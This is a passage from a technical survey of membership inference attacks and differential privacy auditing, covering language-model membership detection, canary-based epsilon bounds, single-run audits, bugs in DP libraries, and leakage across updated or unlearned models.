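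Even with the nearly exact reference, the attack identified few members, partly because training on some documents changed the model's predictions for others. Most of the inserted text came from scientific papers, and papers that the model never saw became about 4% more probable, almost twice the effect of training on a particular paper. If all documents share a single threshold, it must be so high to exclude these unseen papers that the attack misses members among other kinds of documents.

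Using a separate threshold for each kind of document, together with the noise adjustment, raised the share of members caught from 3.8% to 31.4%. The two models were the same, so 3.8% was far from an upper limit on what they leak. Each separate threshold is set using few non-members, so it is less reliable than the single threshold. Without the noise adjustment, the separate thresholds caught 52% of short posts from question-and-answer sites but only 5.5% of full scientific papers.

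An attack's success also depends on which tokens it measures. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports that the evidence of membership is much stronger at the tokens a model predicts wrongly, so averaging over all tokens dilutes it. Similarly, Banaei and colleagues raised the AUC from 0.77 to 0.82 by combining their best reference with an attack that concentrates on the least predictable tokens.

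A long document that a model sees only once seems to leave a faint trace, and further training weakens it. Documents inserted in roughly the first sixth of the training stage kept at most about a fifth of their peak effect by the end. Repetition, by contrast, made documents easier to detect. On scientific papers, Banaei and colleagues identified 6% of members after one exposure, 14% after two, 41% after four and 79% after eight, although these figures come from only about 100 pairs per level of repetition.

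Weak signals from individual documents add up over a collection. With the nearly exact reference, 13 matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting, at a 5% significance level, that the model had trained on the inserted documents. But the test works only if the non-members are comparable to the documents being tested. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 scientific papers that the model had never seen with posts from question-and-answer sites, the test wrongly identified the papers as members more than 99.9% of the time. A larger collection would not correct this error, because all the papers' scores shift in the same direction.

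### Telling a weak attack from little leakage

The low scores in these studies had different causes, and in most cases a second experiment revealed the cause.

| Low score | Most likely cause | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| LiRA on HAMP and on self-supervised learning | The attack used the wrong signal, and the average hid exposed records | An adapted attack caught about three times as many ordinary members, and canaries raised the figure again |
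| LiRA on RelaxLoss, SELENA and data-free distillation | The average hid exposed records | The same attack succeeded on canaries |
| Pooled tests of medical models | The average hid exposed patients | Some patients had an individual AUC near 1 |
| LiRA on DP-SGD with a very large ε | Probably less leakage, at moderate accuracy | The same kind of test caught every canary in undefended models |
| Language models without a reference model | The attack was too weak | A close reference raised the AUC from 0.52 to 0.77 on the same documents |
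| Language models with strong references, after one pass | Mostly little leakage per document | More reference models stopped helping, and repeated training made detection easy |

An auditor who gets a low score can check whether the attack is able to detect leakage at all. The easiest check is to run it where leakage is certain, for example on mislabelled canaries or on a copy of the model that has trained on the data many times. If the attack fails there too, its failure on the real model is very little evidence that the model doesn't leak. If it succeeds, the auditor still needs to know that the canaries suit the training method. Mislabelled canaries would make self-supervised learning look safe, for example, because it doesn't train on the labels.

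Strengthening the attack in more than one way also helps. Hayes and colleagues gained almost nothing from using more than 128 reference models, but the choice of signal made a large difference. Banaei and colleagues gained most from changing the thresholds. A score that holds steady through all such changes is better evidence of low leakage than one tested only with more computation.

An auditor who controls the training can get the clearest evidence by adding randomly chosen records and measuring how the model's outputs on them differ from those of a model trained without them. If the outputs clearly differ and the attack still fails, the attack is too weak. If even the most unusual records cause no measurable difference, the model probably leaks little through those outputs, though it may still leak through others. Banaei and colleagues did not test attacks that use the model's gradients,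 its internal activations or additional queries, and no experiment can test attacks that haven't been invented yet.

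## How attack results become bounds on differential privacy

A successful attack can prove that a model is less private than its developer claims, because differential privacy limits how well any membership inference attack can do. If an attack exceeds the limit for some ε, the training procedure does not satisfy differential privacy at that ε. An auditor can therefore convert an attack's true positive rate and false positive rate into a lower bound on ε.

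### From error rates to epsilon

Written as a formula, an (ε, δ) guarantee requires that, for any record and any set of possible trained models,

Pr(the model is in the set, record included) ≤ e^ε × Pr(the model is in the set, record left out) + δ.

Now let the set be all the models on which an attack flags the record as a member. The probability on the left is then the attack's TPR, and the probability on the right is its FPR:

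TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ, and therefore ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR).

The set can also be all models for which the attack labels the record a non-member, which gives ε ≥ ln((1 − FPR − δ) / (1 − TPR)). An attack that identifies only non-members with confidence can therefore still prove leakage.

The formula gives higher lower bounds on ε for attacks with few false alarms. The broad and narrow attacks compared earlier both had a balanced accuracy of 60%. Ignoring δ and sampling error, the broad attack (60% TPR, 40% FPR) shows that ε is at least ln 1.5, or about 0.4, while the narrow one (20.1% TPR, 0.1% FPR) shows that it is at least ln 201, or about 5.3.

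The TPR and FPR in this formula are rates for one record over many training runs, whereas most attack papers calculate them over many records in one model. The auditor therefore has to pick one record, called a canary, and train models repeatedly with and without it.

### A worked example

An auditor trains 1,000 models with a canary and 1,000 without it, and runs two attacks on all of them. The auditor sets δ to 0.

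| | Strong attack | Weak attack |
|---|---|---|
| Models with the canary that the attack flags | 100 | 20 |
| Models without the canary that the attack flags | 5 | 5 |
| ε calculated from the raw rates | 3.00 | 1.39 |
| Lower confidence limit for the TPR | 8.21% | 1.23% |
| Upper confidence limit for the FPR | 1.16% | 1.16% |
| ε that the attack proves | 1.95 | 0.05 |

The attack could have achieved its raw rates by luck, so the auditor calculates a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for each rate, which is the range of true rates reasonably consistent with the count under the exact binomial distribution. The auditor then uses the least favourable end of each interval. Each limit is wrong at most 2.5% of the time, so the bound on ε holds with at least 95% confidence. For the strong attack, 8.21 / 1.163 is 7.06, and its logarithm is 1.95. For the weak attack, 1.226 / 1.163 is 1.054, and its logarithm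 is 0.05.

Both bounds are correct for the same training procedure. But if the developer had claimed an ε of 1, only the strong attack would have refuted the claim.

The number of models also limits the ε an audit can prove. Even a perfect attack on these 2,000 models would prove an ε of only 5.6. *UniAud* (Liu and Xiong, 2025) gives the same ceiling for 1,000 trials. The ceiling rises so slowly that proving an ε of 10 this way would require about 81,000 models with the canary and as many without it.

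### Canaries designed to stand out

*Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea, 2020) used this procedure to test DP-SGD and found that existing attacks gave only weak lower bounds on ε. One attack, which planted altered images in the training data, never gave a lower bound above 0.11 on a dataset of clothing photos, even when training added no noise and so had no privacy guarantee. DP-SGD's cap on each record's influence was enough to defeat the attack.

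They therefore designed a canary that is detectable even if it changes the model only slightly. They found the direction in which the training images vary least, made an image along it, and gave it the label to which the model assigned the lowest probability. Ordinary images hardly move the model in that direction, so even a limited change is noticeable. If the auditor inserts k copies, the guarantee allows a factor of e^(kε) instead of e^ε, so the auditor divides the result by k. With the new canaries, they proved lower bounds on ε that were about ten times higher than those from earlier methods and within about a factor of ten of the proven upper limit.

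Even such an artificial canary is a fair test of differential privacy, which promises to protect every possible record.

In 2021, Nasr and colleagues compared attackers of different strengths. The usual proof for DP-SGD assumes an attacker who sees the model after every training step and can choose the canary's gradient, the change to the weights computed from that record. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023) report that the 2021 audit showed the proof to be tight against this attacker, meaning that the lower and upper bounds nearly met.

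That work left open whether the proof was tight only for artificial datasets, and it required many training runs. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023), also by Nasr and colleagues, obtained tight bounds on natural datasets with two training runs, provided the auditor sees every update, so that each training step supplies a new observation. Earlier audits made no assumptions about how training protects privacy, but an auditor who knows that DP-SGD adds Gaussian noise can draw a stronger conclusion from the same number of observations.

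### Auditing with one training run

Even two extra runs may be too many for a large model. In *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, Steinke and colleagues test many canaries in a single run instead of testing one canary in many runs:

1. Choose a set of canaries, and toss a fair coin for each one to decide whether it goes into the training data.
2. Train one model on the chosen canaries and the ordinary data.
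3. Score every canary, for example by its loss.
4. Guess that the canaries with the strongest signs of membership were included and those with the weakest were left out. Make no guess about the rest.
5. Convert the number of correct guesses into a lower bound on ε.

The auditor cannot apply the earlier formula to the TPR and FPR of these guesses, because Clopper-Pearson intervals assume independent trials and the canaries all influence the same model. Treating the canaries as a group would be valid but useless, because 1,000 records together may change the probability of a result by a factor of e^(1,000ε).

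Steinke and colleagues use the independence of the coin tosses instead. Before training, the odds that a given canary is included are even. If δ is 0, seeing the model can multiply those odds by at most e^ε, even for someone who knows how every other coin fell. Each guess is therefore correct with probability at most e^ε / (e^ε + 1), regardless of the other guesses. This means the number of correct guesses is no more likely to reach any given total than the number of heads in as many tosses of a coin with that bias. When δ is above 0, the bound includes an additional term.

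Suppose the auditor makes 100 guesses and gets 90 right. With 95% confidence, the true success rate is at least 83.6%, so ε is at least ln(0.836 / 0.164), or about 1.6. If a weaker attack gets only 65 right, the lower bound on ε is about 0.26.

Steinke and colleagues audited a CIFAR-10 classifier whose ε was proven to be at most 4. With access to the intermediate models, they proved that ε was at least 1.8. The canaries reduced the classifier's accuracy by less than 5%.

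*Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) works out when a single training run can and cannot give a useful bound, treating each coin toss as a bit sent through a noisy channel. Liu and Xiong point out that canaries interfere with one another during training, and that ranking them makes the guess about each one depend on the scores of the others. Adding canaries provides more guesses but can make the model less accurate.

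Liu and Xiong replace the usual canaries with unrelated synthetic ones and judge each without ranking it against the rest. They report that this matches audits that use thousands of runs. The basic version trains on a dataset made for the audit, so it tests whether the training code meets its privacy guarantee but doesn't measure how exposed the people in a particular dataset are. A second version trains on the ordinary task and the audit task together.

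### A better attack in the same audit

One-run audits usually use a simple loss attack. *Detectability without Interference* (2026), which designs canaries for these audits, leaves out LiRA and RMIA because training reference models would defeat the purpose of a single run. The quantile attack adjusts for each record's difficulty without reference models, so Liu and colleagues tried it instead.

The table compares the quantile attack with the loss attack in two auditing procedures, one by Steinke and colleagues and one by Mahloujifar and colleagues. In the second, the auditor arranges the canaries in small sets, trains on one from each set and guesses which one was used. The models were CIFAR-10 classifiers trained with DP-SGD, and the auditor saw only the finished model. Each cell gives the audited ε with the loss attack and then with the quantile attack, averaged over five runs.

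| Training records | Canaries among them | Steinke and colleagues' procedure | Mahloujifar and colleagues' procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | All | 0.181 → 0.280 | 0.175 → 0.240 |
| 5,000 | Half | 0.299 → 0.279 | 0.234 → 0.486 |
| 10,000 | All | 0.202 → 0.201 | 0.172 → 0.339 |
| 10,000 | Half | 0.227 → 0.341 | 0.115 → 0.217 |
| 20,000 | All | 0.055 → 0.146 | 0.086 → 0.246 |
| 20,000 | Half | 0.128 → 0.165 | 0.191 → 0.313 |
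| 47,500 | 2,500 | 0.159 → 0.210 | 0.147 → 0.134 |

The quantile attack gave the higher bound in 11 of the 14 comparisons and nearly tripled it in one setting. With this attack, Mahloujifar and colleagues' procedure gave the higher bound in four settings and the other auditing procedure did in three. With access to the intermediate models, however, their procedure is much tighter.

Liu and colleagues tried many numbers of guesses and kept the highest bound from each run, as earlier researchers had. This inflates the figures for both attacks, so they are not strict 95% bounds, though the comparison between them is still informative. The figures are all below 0.5, so even the better attack leaves most of the possible leakage unmeasured. The better attack also needs between 10,000 and 20,000 known non-members to learn from.

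### Audits that leave the training data alone

Inserting or withholding training records can be impractical when a company trains on a continuous stream of data, and impossible once the model has been trained. Some audits therefore create the comparison records after training.

*PANORAMIA*, by Kazmi, Lautraite and colleagues, trains a generative model on some of the members and uses it to produce synthetic non-members. An attack then tries to separate the remaining members from the synthetic records. Part of the attack's success may come from flaws in the synthetic records, so *PANORAMIA* also trains a baseline classifier that has no access to the target model. The baseline gives a lower bound on c, a measure of how unrealistic the synthetic records are. The attack gives a lower bound on c + ε, and subtracting the baseline's bound from it gives the estimate of ε.

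This estimate is not a lower bound on ε. Suppose the attack gives a lower bound of 2.0 on c + ε and the baseline gives a lower bound of 1.5 on c, so the estimate of ε is 0.5. If c is really 1.9, the evidence supports an ε of only 0.1. A weak baseline therefore makes the target model seem to leak more than it does.

*Observational Auditing of Label Privacy* (Kalemaj, Melis and colleagues, 2026) makes the task easier by auditing only the labels. In advertising data, for example, the secret may be whether a user clicked, while the rest of the record is not sensitive. After training, a coin toss for each record decides whether the attacker sees the real label or a substitute from a proxy, such as an earlier saved version of the model. The attacker then uses the trained model to guess whether the label is real.

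A plausible label is much easier to produce than a plausible record. On advertising data and CIFAR-10, Kalemaj and colleagues report bounds that match those of audits that alter the training data. Their formula includes an allowance for an imperfect proxy, but the auditor has to justify the size of that allowance. If the substitute labels are easier to spot than the allowance assumes, the audit overestimates leakage. The audit can still underestimate leakage if the attack is weak. The method also does not measure membership, so it would not help a patient who wants to keep their presence in the data secret.

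### Is the proof loose or the attack weak?

*Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) cites results on CIFAR-10 in which accuracy above 80% required an ε of about 8. That guarantee allows one training example to change the probability of an output by a factor of about 3,000. Developers hope that the true ε, the smallest for which the guarantee holds, is much lower. It must lie between the audited lower bound and the proven upper bound, but the audit alone cannot show where.

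Tight audits have largely closed the gap between the lower bound from attacks and the upper bound from the proof for the powerful attacker that the proof assumes. It remains unclear how much an attacker can learn if they can only insert an ordinary record and see only the final model. Theoretical work has found settings where hiding the intermediate models improves privacy, so the proof may overstate what this attacker can learn.

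Weak audits have also contributed to the gap. Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, noticed that the proof holds for any starting weights, and chose weights that made the canary easier to detect. For models with a proven ε of 10 trained on 1,000 records, they report an audited ε of 7.21 on handwritten digits and 6.95 on CIFAR-10. On the full datasets, the figures were 6.48 and 4.96. These audits used only the final model, which means that poor tests caused much of the earlier gap. But an ordinary developer does not choose starting weights to help an attacker, and the true ε for ordinary weights could be lower.

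The choice of canary matters too. Modi and colleagues trained models with a proven ε of 10 and audited them with three kinds of canary. For each kind, they trained 200 models with the canary and 200 without it. They then repeated the audits with a filter that removes the records with the largest gradients from each class during training.

| Canary | Digits | Digits, with filter | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, with filter |
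|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled image | 2.45 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Image altered to fool the model | 3.03 | 0 | 1.14 | 0.07 |
| Jagielski and colleagues' canary | 3.46 | 0 | 2.93 | 0 |

Without the filter, the audited ε on CIFAR-10 ranges from 0.47 to 2.93 for the same training procedure. An auditor who tried only mislabelled images would have missed most of the leakage the best canary revealed.

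The filter lowers the audited ε to almost zero, while the proven ε stays at 10. Modi and colleagues accept that filtering may reduce the true ε, or that the tests may be unable to detect the remaining leakage. The filter removes records that influence the model unusually strongly, as effective canaries usually do. The researchers tried to design an image that would escape the filter, but the filter still removed it long before training ended.

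An attacker who can set gradients directly can defeat the filter. Modi and colleagues built two groups of canaries, with 500 pulling the model one way and 600 pulling less hard in the opposite direction, so that they cancelled out. The filter removed only the first group and exposed the second. The audited ε for all the canaries together rose from 4.43 to 27.26. This is consistent with the proven ε of 10, which applies to a single record. The attack requires knowledge of the filter's settings, and attempts to reproduce it with ordinary inputs failed.

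A developer who computes the gradients and keeps the intermediate models secret can rule out that attack. Even so, the audited value of 0 shows only that these canaries failed. The filter also has a drawback: in a test where 0.5% of the digits in each class had an unusual colour, it removed all of those digits from training.

Some published lower bounds are less certain than they look. Modi and colleagues point out that many audits choose the best threshold on the same models they use to calculate the bound, which invalidates the stated confidence level. When Modi and colleagues set aside separate models for the final test, their bounds for DP-SGD often fell by a factor of 3 to 10.

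Another common shortcut is to assume that the results with and without the canary follow two Gaussian distributions of equal width. The auditor can then estimate the distance between them from one pair of error rates and use it to calculate ε. Without the assumption, an auditor with 200 models with the canary and 200 without could never prove an ε much above 4.

The shortcut can fail even when the noise is Gaussian, because DP-SGD trains on a random sample of records at each step. If a step includes the canary half the time, the results with the canary follow a mixture of two Gaussians, one of which is the distribution without the canary. Modi and colleagues prove that no single shifted Gaussian gives the same trade-off between errors as this mixture. The same problem can arise when the auditor sees only the final model.

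Their own table uses both shortcuts, as do the audits by Annamalai and De Cristofaro. The high values are good evidence that better canaries and starting weights expose more leakage, but because of the shortcuts, they do not strictly prove that ε is at least 7.21 or 2.93.

### Finding bugs

A lower bound above the claimed upper bound means there is an error in the proof, the code or the audit. In the worked example, a library with a claimed ε of 1 would fail the strong attack's test. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* reports bugs that earlier audits had missed, and *A General Framework for Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2022) found possible violations in existing software.

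Auditors can make such tests more sensitive by isolating a small part of training. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) tests individual updates from four published versions of DP-SGD against their claimed guarantees. It uses very small datasets, where one record has more influence, and runs 10,000 trials for each result.

Attacks are still an inefficient way to find many bugs. They may need a huge number of runs, and a successful attack does not show which line of code is at fault. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that examines the program directly. The test runs the program on two datasets that differ in one record, using the same random numbers. In the second run, every step that adds noise returns its output from the first run. The rest of the program should then behave identically, because only the noisy steps are allowed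 to depend on private data. The test also checks that the inputs to each noisy step differ between the two runs by no more than the programmer assumed when setting the noise.

Tests of 12 open-source libraries led to 13 reported privacy violations. SmartNoise, for example, limited extreme values in the data but then calculated a statistic from the original values. Diffprivlib used only a variable's lower limit to set the noise for linear regression. Opacus, a popular library for DP-SGD, used the exact size of the training set, which the form of the guarantee it relies on is supposed to keep private. In Synthcity, certain settings reduced the noise to zero.

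The errors vary in importance. The leak in Opacus matters mainly for small datasets, and one bug in SmartNoise's privacy accounting made it overestimate the privacy loss. But the range of errors shows that a correct proof does not guarantee a correct implementation. A developer who sets ε to 1 in a faulty library may get much weaker protection than ε = 1 implies, or none.

If a test finds no bugs, that result applies only to the datasets and parts of the program it covered. Cebere and colleagues stopped at the first bug in each implementation, so those implementations may contain more bugs.

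### What proofs and attacks can each establish

Gaucher and colleagues give an example of what a proof of differential privacy can rule out. If ε is 0.1 and δ is 1/(10n), where n is the number of records, no attack with an FPR of at most 1/(2n) can have a two-thirds chance of correctly identifying even one member. No number of failed attacks could establish this, but the proof applies only to code that carries out the procedure it describes.

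Attacks can measure leakage when no proof exists, as is the case for most models. They can also show that a proof's guarantee can barely be improved, or that the code is faulty. All of these results are lower bounds. Jagielski and colleagues compare audits to cryptanalysis, where researchers try to break a cipher, and reject the idea that experiments can measure privacy definitively.

Some attack results apply even to methods that nobody has tested. Gaucher and colleagues study an attack on a published average of d measurements per person over n people, where d is larger than n. They prove that if the typical error in each measurement is well below √d/n, the attacker can, with high probability, identify at least one member at an FPR of at most 1/(2n). The result holds however the curator calculated the estimate or added noise. Every method that accurate is therefore vulnerable to the attack,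 and a developer who wants to prevent it has to publish a less accurate answer or collect more data.

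## Whether to audit once or continuously

An attack score or a bound on ε describes only the model or training procedure that the auditor tested. Some developers release a model once and never update it, but others retrain every week, so within days few people still use the audited model.

A single thorough audit before release makes the most sense when the model will not change afterwards. Fixed weights cannot memorise anything new, and running the same attack again would mostly repeat the first result. A strong audit also takes a lot of computation, since training 256 reference models can occupy one processor for most of a week even when the model is small. If the developer publishes the weights for download, they cannot be recalled, so a later audit would come too late to prevent the harm.

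Audits may need repeating because three things can change. The developer may update the model or delete records from it. The data may drift, so that new training records differ from old ones. Researchers may also find better attacks, which matters even for a model that never changes.

### Updated models

A running average shows why an update can expose the people it adds. Suppose a clinic publishes the average result of a blood test over all its patients so far, and ten new patients join each month. Results in the population are normally distributed with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20. After 99 months, the average over 990 patients is 50.00. A month later, the average over 1,000 patients is 50.10.

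An attacker wants to know whether a woman with a result of 150 joined in the last month. The latest average is little help. Her result would raise it by 0.1, while chance typically moves an average of 1,000 results by about 0.6. But the attacker can turn both averages back into totals and subtract:

1,000 × 50.10 − 990 × 50.00 = 600.

The ten new patients therefore average 60. Her result would raise the average of ten patients by 10, while chance typically moves it by about 6. At an FPR of 1%, a threshold on the average of the ten new patients would detect her 22% of the time, compared with only 1.5% for a threshold on the latest overall average.

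Michel, Basu and Kaufmann (2026), in *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks*, prove that when an average of Gaussian data is updated as records arrive, the versions just before and just after a record is added contain all the evidence of its membership. Earlier versions don't include the record, and later changes come only from records added afterwards. The record's trace in the latest average fades as more records are added, but anyone who saved those two versions can still subtract one from the other years later to test whether the record was included.

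An attacker who doesn't know which month to check has to check them all, and the largest of many chance fluctuations can look like evidence of membership. In simulations by Michel and colleagues, attacks without the date grew weaker as the number of versions increased, but they still did better than an attack on the final average alone.

Isolating one record's effect is harder in a trained model than in an average, but comparing versions of the model still helps an attacker. Jagielski, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *How to Combine Membership-Inference Attacks on Multiple Updated Models*, scored each record under the old and new versions of a model, then subtracted or divided the scores. One target was a simple classifier of clothing photos, trained on 1,000 images and updated with 10 more. The best attack using only the new version was right 52% of the time, compared with 79% for the best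 attack using both. Attacks using both versions were less accurate after larger updates, falling to 70% with 320 new images.

To benefit from comparing a model's old and new versions, the attacker needs scores, not just right or wrong answers. Jagielski and colleagues prove that, under realistic assumptions, knowing whether the old version classified a record correctly adds nothing, because a correct answer from the new version suggests membership whether or not the old version was right.

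As with single models, no attack was best everywhere, and a small example shows why. If a model takes one training step on a record and its loss is a squared distance, the new loss is a fixed fraction of the old one, so dividing the new loss by the old gives a perfect membership test. If the loss is the plain distance, it falls by a fixed amount, so subtracting gives a perfect test. In the experiments, division usually did better after one update, but subtraction did better on the clothing photos after several updates.

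A sequence of model versions can also reveal when a person's data was added. After eight updates to an image classifier, Jagielski and colleagues tried to infer whether an image was in the updates and, if so, which one. They got both right 38% of the time, compared with 6% for guessing. For a medical model, the date could show when a patient became ill.

Michel and colleagues used the comparison of versions to calculate a bound on ε. In a single training step, the change in the weights is the average gradient of the batch multiplied by a known step size. An auditor with the weights can therefore treat the change like the monthly average above and check whether it points in the direction of the canary's gradient. A real update has many steps, which the auditor treats as one large step. If this approximation is poor, the attack is weaker but the bound is still valid, because it is calculated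 from measured error rates.

Michel and colleagues tested their attack on a simple classifier of clothing photos trained with DP-SGD at an ε of 8, using 1,900 trials per audit. As the number of released versions grew, theirs was the only attack whose lower bound on ε stayed above zero. LiRA saw only the final version. They also chose their candidate thresholds on separate runs and corrected for trying 99 of them, which avoids a common flaw in earlier audits. However, the main results come from one small model, and the auditor knew when the canary was inserted.

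Inserting the canary later in training gave higher bounds. An audit that inserts canaries only at the start could therefore understate the risk to people whose records arrive in later updates. Michel and colleagues do not know how to choose the best insertion time in advance.

Updates also affect the overall differential privacy guarantee. If each record is used in only one update, an ε of 1 per update remains an ε of 1 overall. If the developer retrains on the same records 12 times and releases every version, the total can reach 12. An audit that checks only the latest version against an ε of 1 does not test that total.

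### Deleted records

Deletion can expose a person even more clearly than joining does. Suppose the woman in the example asks the clinic to remove her result, and the average changes from 50.10 over 1,000 patients to 50.00 over 999. If those averages are exact, the difference between the totals is 150, which is her result. Her joining revealed less because nine other people joined at the same time. Machine unlearning creates the same risk when an attacker can compare the models before and after a deletion.

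Fu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Timing is Everything*, attacked models that gained and lost training records at every update, with some records leaving and returning several times. The attacker trains a shadow model, updates it in a similar sequence, and records how its confidence in each record changes. A second neural network learns from these histories to recognise when a record enters or leaves the training set. The attacker then applies this network to the target model's confidence and pairs each entry with the next exit.

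The table compares this method with an attack on each version separately and with one that looks for large changes between neighbouring versions. The figures are F1 scores, which combine precision and TPR and have a maximum of 100. "Versions" measures how accurately the attacker identifies the versions trained on a record, and "periods" measures how well the inferred periods of membership match the real ones.

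| Attack | Language model, versions | Language model, periods | Image model, versions | Image model, periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 91.3 | 84.2 | 79.4 | 71.4 |
| Each version separately | 77.6 | 57.0 | 69.9 | 41.9 |
| Neighbouring versions | 57.9 | 55.7 | 51.4 | 35.3 |

Michel and colleagues found all the evidence in one pair of neighbouring versions, but their strongest attack relies on knowing the insertion date. Fu and colleagues, who got poor results from neighbouring versions, assume an attacker who doesn't know that date. In one of Fu and colleagues' examples, the model's confidence in a deleted record kept fluctuating during later updates, sometimes by more than it had changed at the deletion. Without the date, an attacker can easily mistake such a fluctuation for the record being added or deleted. An outsider therefore gains more from a long history, but an auditor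 who controls the insertion can rely on the versions just before and after it.

The F1 scores probably overstate the danger to most people. Every record in the test was a member at some point, so the scores do not measure how often the attack would wrongly label someone who was never in the data as a member. The attack on separate versions reached 77.6 largely by labelling nearly every record a member. The target models were also badly overfitted. The language model in the table classified 99% of its training sentences correctly but only 43% of new ones.

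Limiting access to old versions helps. In a test on the same language model, the score for identifying versions fell from 90 with access to every version to 73 with a random half and 48 with a quarter. An attacker who can only query the model must have asked about the person before the developer withdrew the old version, but someone who downloaded the weights can query that version at any time.

Differential privacy gave the strongest protection but reduced accuracy a lot. On an image model, a total ε of 10 cut the attack's score from 78 to 26 and accuracy on new images from 72% to 41%.

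Deleting one person's record can increase the risk to others. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* cites earlier work in which removing the most vulnerable records made other records vulnerable. After a large deletion, an auditor therefore needs to test the remaining records as well as the deleted ones.

### Drift in the data

If the developer does not retrain the model, drift in the data cannot add information about the training records to the weights. Drift can still change an attack's false positive rate, because new non-members may be harder or easier for the model than the ones the attacker used to set a threshold.

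Retraining on drifted data can increase leakage. Jagielski and colleagues trained a classifier to separate animals from vehicles on 5,000 images, then updated it with 50 images that included new kinds of each. In the hard case, the original training images showed cats and aeroplanes, and the new kinds were birds and cars. In the easy case, the categories went from cats and cars to dogs and trucks. The table gives the accuracy of the attack that divides the losses, when the developer updated the model using only the new images.

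| Strength of the shift | Hard case | Easy case |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55.9% | 68.5% |
| 0.6 | 63.4% | 58.1% |
| 1.0 | 68.7% | 56.2% |

Members and non-members came from the same shifted data, so the attack could not succeed just by telling old kinds of image from new ones. Jagielski and colleagues say the hard case arises because a model must change a lot to fit unfamiliar data and memorises the new records in the process.

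They conclude that drastic drift is riskier than gradual drift, but the easy case does not support this. Its mildest shift gave almost the same accuracy as the strongest shift in the hard case. With only 50 new images per update, chance may also have affected the figures. The experiment justifies auditing again after a major change in the data, but not assuming that mild drift is safe.

Drift can also invalidate the models and data used in the audit. Reference models trained on last year's data may no longer match the target model. If the auditor compares new members with old non-members, the attack may succeed by detecting the data's age instead of membership, as happened in several tests of language models.

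### Better attacks on an unchanged model

An unchanged model can look less private under a new attack, even though it leaks no more than before. Stronger tests by Aerni and colleagues made several defences look less private in this way. A model that showed little leakage under an old attack is therefore worth testing again when a stronger attack becomes available.

This kind of repeat audit may need much less computation than the first one. If the new attack uses the same outputs as LiRA or RMIA, the auditor can run it with the reference models from the original audit, so the auditor has good reason to keep those models and a list of the records that trained each one. If the weights are already published, the result comes too late to prevent that release, but it can still change the developer's next one.

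### Estimates between full audits

A company that updates its model every day cannot run a full audit each time, so researchers have looked for quicker estimates. The loss ratio, for example, takes minutes to compute. Other methods estimate leakage for the whole model or try to find the most exposed records.

*Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (Dodd, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many members LiRA would catch. For image classifiers, it finds the loss that only 0.1% of members exceed, then measures the share of non-members above it. Difficult images normally have high loss, but training on them can lower it. If many non-members have a higher loss than nearly all members, the model has probably memorised many difficult images. The method makes use of the loss attack's ability to identify non-members much better than members.

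Across ten network designs and four datasets, a straight line fitted to this measure predicted LiRA's TPR at 0.1% FPR with a typical error of 3.6 percentage points. The error was 4.6 points for RMIA with two reference models and 8.6 points for the generalisation gap. When Dodd and colleagues left one dataset out of the fit and predicted its results, the error rose to 6.4 points.

An error of 3.6 points is small for a model on which LiRA identifies 30% of members, but too large for well-trained models like those of Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues, where LiRA identified between 0.5% and 3%. Auditors can use the estimate to detect that a new version leaks much more than the last one, but not to confirm that a model leaks very little.

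Language models need a different measure because their losses have a similar spread for members and non-members. Dodd and colleagues use the AUC of the ordinary loss attack. This AUC predicted LiRA's TPR with an error of 1.8 points, but that result comes from only five models.

For individual records, *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* starts from linear regression. There, one estimate of how much a record's loss would rise if the developer left it out is

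2 × e² × h / (1 − h).

The error e is how far the prediction is from the record's true value. The leverage h, between 0 and 1, measures how unusual the record's features are. With the same error, a record with a leverage of 0.5 scores about 100 times as high as one with a leverage of 0.01. Records that are both unusual and badly predicted are therefore most at risk. For a neural network, the method applies the same idea only to the last layer, which takes a thousandth or less of the time needed to train 200 reference models.

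To test the method, the researchers selected the 5% of records with the highest scores and checked how many of LiRA's most vulnerable 1% were among them. Random selection would find 5%. The method found 90% on images of blood cells, 63% on CIFAR-10, 37% on CIFAR-100 and 29% on a fully fine-tuned language model. It found 8% on a language model with only its last layer trained, fewer than the raw loss did. It also agreed less well with RMIA than with LiRA, particularly when the models predicted numbers instead of classes. The method can therefore help an auditor choose which records to attack first, but a low score does not show that a person is safe.

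Checking the weights alone requires no data. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* examines the singular values of each weight matrix, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. One summary, the stable rank, divides the sum of the squared singular values by the largest squared value. It is 1 if the matrix acts in a single direction and higher if it uses many directions about equally. Models with a higher stable rank were more vulnerable to LiRA overall, and stable rank was more strongly linked to this vulnerability than the generalisation gap was. A different summary tracked LiRA's success at 0.1% FPR better than stable rank did.

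These results come from simple fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10 and one tabular dataset. A correlation between models can help an auditor rank them, but not estimate what share of members an attack would catch.

| Estimate | What it uses | Agreement with LiRA | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dodd and colleagues | Losses on training and test records | Typical error of 3.6 points for image models and 1.8 for language models | Too imprecise for models with low leakage, and weaker on new datasets |
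| Per-record score | One trained model and its training records | Finds 8% to 90% of LiRA's top 1% | Misses many exposed records on some models |
| Weight spectra | Weights only | Correlates with AUC and with TPR at low FPR | Gives no leakage rate, and tested only on simple networks |

All three methods are designed to predict LiRA's results, so they can miss whatever LiRA misses. They also examine only one version of a model at a time. In the clinic example, a person's effect on the latest average shrinks every month, but an attacker with the right two averages can detect that person as easily as before. The estimated risk for the newest model could likewise fall while the series of released models stays just as revealing. Dodd and colleagues suggest using their method to monitor models that companies retrain regularly, but they mainly tested it on separately trained models, not successive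 versions of one.

### False alarms from repeated tests

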